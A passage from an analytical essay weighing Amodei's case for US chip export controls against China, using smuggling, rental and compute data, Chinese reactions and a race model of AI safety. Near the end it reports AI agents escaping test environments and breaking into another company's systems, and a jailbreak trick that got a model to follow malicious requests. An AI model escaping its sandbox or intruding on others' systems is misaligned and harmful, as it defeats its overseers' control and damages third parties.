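Two other researchers also accused Amodei of commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that he was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, argued that a company which presents AI as decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its influence and valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the market.

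The Chinese government's response was milder. Asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all sides should work for AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. The business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) that Guo added that spreading threat narratives and pursuing confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony, but those words match the ministry's 9 September statement on distillation, issued three days before the essay.

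### Anger at Anthropic's other actions

Much of the hostility towards Amodei in 2026 had little to do with his argument about chips. Anthropic restricted access to its services for Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, and on 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese commentators replied that Anthropic was a thief crying "thief" (贼喊捉贼), because it had trained its own models on internet data without permission. The commerce ministry later called distillation a normal and neutral technique that American companies use too.

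Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, opens a long critique by focusing on privacy. It cites a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. The writers ask how a company that believes it is saving humanity came to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

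The access restrictions weaken one part of the case for chip controls, though none of this refutes the case as a whole. In February 2025 Amodei proposed selling China access to American models. Seven months later his company, Anthropic, cut off Chinese-controlled firms. China's commerce ministry has since complained that some American AI companies impose broad geographical limits on their users. People in China could cite these restrictions as a reason not to accept American models as a substitute for American chips.

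Some Chinese commentators were more sympathetic. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the news site Guancha, argued in the ChinaTalk collection that Amodei fears the spread of dangerous capabilities rather than any particular country, and noted that he had also refused the Pentagon. This explains his consistency better than greed does, but it overlooks that the nature of China's government also matters to his argument, as he had made clear to Schneider.

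Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks that political analysts in Beijing often miss the sincerity of beliefs like Amodei's because they look for financial or political motives. When she described Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who works closely with AI researchers, he could hardly believe there was nothing more to it.

Zhang also describes a post that the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Liu feared a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems, and compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang called the comparison abhorrent, but reported that most Chinese readers who commented on the post supported it.

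In 2025, an engineer denied that AI was like a nuclear weapon. Liu, by contrast, thinks as Amodei does that whoever alone holds the most advanced AI could have decisive power over everyone else. But he disagrees with Amodei about whom to fear and what to do. He wants companies to release frontier AI openly and cheaply so that nobody has a monopoly. Amodei's worry about authoritarian governments applies to this proposal too, since they could use the open models as freely as anyone else.

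## Where the argument is disputed and what the evidence shows

By December 2026 researchers could check much of Amodei's forecast against trade statistics, satellite images and newer models.

### Legal sales, smuggling and rented chips

Amodei wanted a ban on the H20, and in April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export it. In July the administration said it would grant these licences. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimated that three Chinese companies had ordered over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. China could have acquired a million AI chips without smuggling any, though H20s were much weaker than H100s for training. By October the administration had approved exports only in limited quantities, according to IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025).

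President Trump made a larger concession in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the H100's full processing power and more memory. IFP estimated that clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage in training, so a Chinese company with older chips could match an American supercomputer by paying about 50% more. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their compute shortage in the short term.

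Smugglers brought more chips into China, and not only through the diversion alleged in the $2.5 billion Supermicro case. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian countries, and maps the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

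Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found at least $11 billion of this trade in public statistics for 2026 alone, more than the $10 billion that Amodei thought would be hard to hide. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times more than the value Taiwan records exporting to China, because many travel through countries such as Malaysia. The customs category includes ordinary servers, so the analysts used average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server to infer that the shipments included AI chips.

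Amodei assumed that China could not smuggle in millions of chips without anyone noticing. That may still be literally true, since the number smuggled seems to be below two million and analysts did notice, but the smuggling continued after they noticed it.

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have capped chip exports to most countries. This might have limited the rentals, but the Trump administration dropped the framework before it took effect. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began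 mapping the rentals in August 2026, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

On 19 November 2026, the US introduced a rule that restricts Chinese AI developers' use of American compute in overseas data centres, adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, calls it the biggest export-control move of Trump's second term. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule leaves a gap, because Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the US and use them from abroad.

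Supply was already tightening before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set its overseas partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. It also reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, which suggests that even leaky controls make advanced chips scarce in China.

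Amodei's claim was about well-enforced controls, which the US lacked for most of this period. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agency. The department blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026. It is therefore too early to know what strict enforcement can achieve.

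### China's own chips

Amodei's prediction about Chinese production has held up better. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output, 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, match those the Council on Foreign Relations gives in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, where it generously assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026) used different inputs in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and reached about the same share for 2026. They expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 6 million, and Huawei's flagship to deliver about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much compute as the whole US in 2026.

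Huawei's data centres reflect this shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They estimated the site's compute to be equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

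Estimates of China's total compute range from about a ninth to a sixth of the American total. Parrack (2026) estimates the US advantage at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium counted the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, and projected the gap under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the US enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

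| US policy | US compute relative to China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027 the size of the US advantage depends mostly on American export controls. By 2030 the growth of Chinese chip production matters about as much, since the US has the same fivefold advantage with strict controls and fast Chinese growth as with loose controls and slow growth.

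In February 2025 Rhodium Group warned that Chinese factories could improve even without the newest chipmaking machines. The chip manufacturer SMIC had reportedly raised the share of usable chips on its Huawei production line from 20% to 40% in a year, and Dutch and Japanese companies could still service the machines in its factories. Somala and Bye nevertheless expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and will probably not have its own versions ready before then.

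### A large compute gap and a short lead

The US has much more compute, but its models may not be far better than China's. Wang put the US lead at six to nine months in November 2026, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives several months or more. Stanford researchers found in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. These judgements can be compatible, because when models improve quickly, two that are months apart may get similar scores on the same test.

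The lead is short partly because no single company has all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that even Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, and warned that China could catch up by concentrating its smaller supply in a single project. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research only about 1.9 times faster. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

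Amodei's own figures also imply a fairly short lead. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold each year, a country with one-seventh of the compute can match an American model after about 17 months (log₄ 7 ≈ 1.4 years) even if it gets no more chips, and sooner if it does. A lead of six to nine months is therefore compatible with chips being very important.

The evidence still suggests that frontier models require large amounts of compute. Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that China's top developers rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies name compute as a main constraint. Kimi K3 doesn't refute the need for compute, because Chinese companies could still rent large numbers of Nvidia chips when Moonshot released it.

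But withholding chips may not be enough to keep powerful AI from China. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase it overnight by distilling American models, stealing them or copying companies' secret training methods. He cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. A thief needs chips to run a stolen model but avoids the cost of training it.

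Anthropic blames distillation for much of China's progress, but its May 2026 paper does not estimate how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. A better test may now be under way, because the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggling, rentals and distillation in the same month (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*). If Anthropic is right, the US lead should grow as Chinese companies train their next models.

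More chips would help the US even if both countries had equally good models. Parrack calculates that the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. By Amodei's definition that world would be bipolar, because China would have powerful AI, though much less of it.

### How fast AI changes national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a lead of a year or two would be decisive. He responded to Anthropic's May 2026 paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. Ding has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

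Ding accepts that AI might spread faster, especially if it speeds up its own development, but he thinks organisations will still need time to adapt. He cites a small OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time its three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redefine their jobs around supervising AI agents. An army or a national economy would have far more to change.

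Anthropic argued that a government could deploy a new military capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that Anthropic's source for this claim was a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated how much AI drones can do.

Hacking is a stronger example for Anthropic because a government that already has skilled hackers can use a better model without reorganising its economy. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It warned that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against critical American infrastructure. Ding saw some validity in this but was not convinced that AI would help attackers more than defenders.

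He also rejects Amodei's claim that China could take a commanding lead if the two countries had equally good AI. In his view, China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it can invent or copy a technology but is slow to put it to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's armed forces lag well behind America's in using civilian technology. If AI follows the same pattern, the US would have the advantage when both countries have equally good models. However, cloud computing is only one precedent, and a government may try harder to adopt a technology it considers vital to its security.

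Ding thinks more than two scenarios are possible. He argues that Chinese parity in AI need not entrench authoritarian rule around the world, just as the internet did not make China, Russia or Iran democratic. The industry is also not splitting neatly into American and Chinese halves. For example, the American company Perplexity has offered its customers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

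Ding's argument about adoption has held up better than his joke that human-level AI is always two years away. In December 2026, Rhodium Group wrote that AI that builds its successors without human help was not yet possible but might be near. Even if such AI arrived on Amodei's schedule, it could still take years to change an army.

### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner, and that the US would do better to keep China dependent on American compute. Huawei has indeed become central to China's AI industry. Nvidia would earn a great deal from Chinese sales, and Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

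Anthropic replied that the Chinese government was investing heavily in its own chips years before the controls. IFP thought that H200 sales would add to China's compute and do little to slow its chip industry. Huang's plan also requires China's cooperation, and Rhodium describes the Chinese government as trying to do without American chips even when it could buy them.

Rhodium wrote in February 2025 that US policy had already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on timing. If Amodei is right that the critical period will come well before China catches up, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the late 2030s will be too late to matter. If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, as Ding thinks plausible, the US will have delayed China only briefly and helped create a competitor that future controls cannot reach.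 In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Wessner concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and argues that the US should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Amodei wants a lead of up to two years so that American companies can slow down and make their systems safe. Bauschard asks how China would react to the prospect of such a lead. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests elsewhere or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. A move against Taiwan would be especially serious because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, is based there.

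Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled an AI race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Ding cites against Anthropic. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams on a scale from 0 to 1. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

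Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore:

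s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If it extends its lead to 0.4, it can maintain 0.8, which is a simplified version of Amodei's argument. But if the measures that extend the lead also raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5, lower than at the start. Ding has a similar worry, that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety. The model cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how to measure the lead (Δ) or enmity (e) for the US and China.

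Ding also quotes the paper's finding that when teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams increases the danger if capability is low and reduces it if capability is high. This is a reason to doubt that fewer competitors always means more safety, but it does not bear directly on how large the American lead should be.

The model also exposes a gap in Amodei's 2025 argument. The lead that matters is over the closest competitor, which for an American company is usually another American company. A two-year lead over China would make AI safer only if American companies agreed to use the time for safety or the government made them. Amodei's 2026 proposal to coordinate the pace of development among democracies addresses this gap.

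Serious accidents happened in the summer of 2026 even though American companies were months ahead of China. Parrack recounts how OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic points out that Chinese developers do less safety testing. It cites a US government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but it does not show that American companies can control their own agents.

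Parrack suggests that the US devote compute to safety instead of giving up months of its lead. The US could use twice as much compute for AI research as China does, keep pulling ahead, and use much of the rest for safety and security. He considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might break down, or the US might accidentally let China pull ahead.

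Amodei's plan needs the consistent enforcement that the US lacked until November 2026. Rhodium thinks the US will probably not commit fully to either strict controls or open trade, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. China would then continue to build its own chip industry, and the US might not gain a lead long enough to slow down safely.
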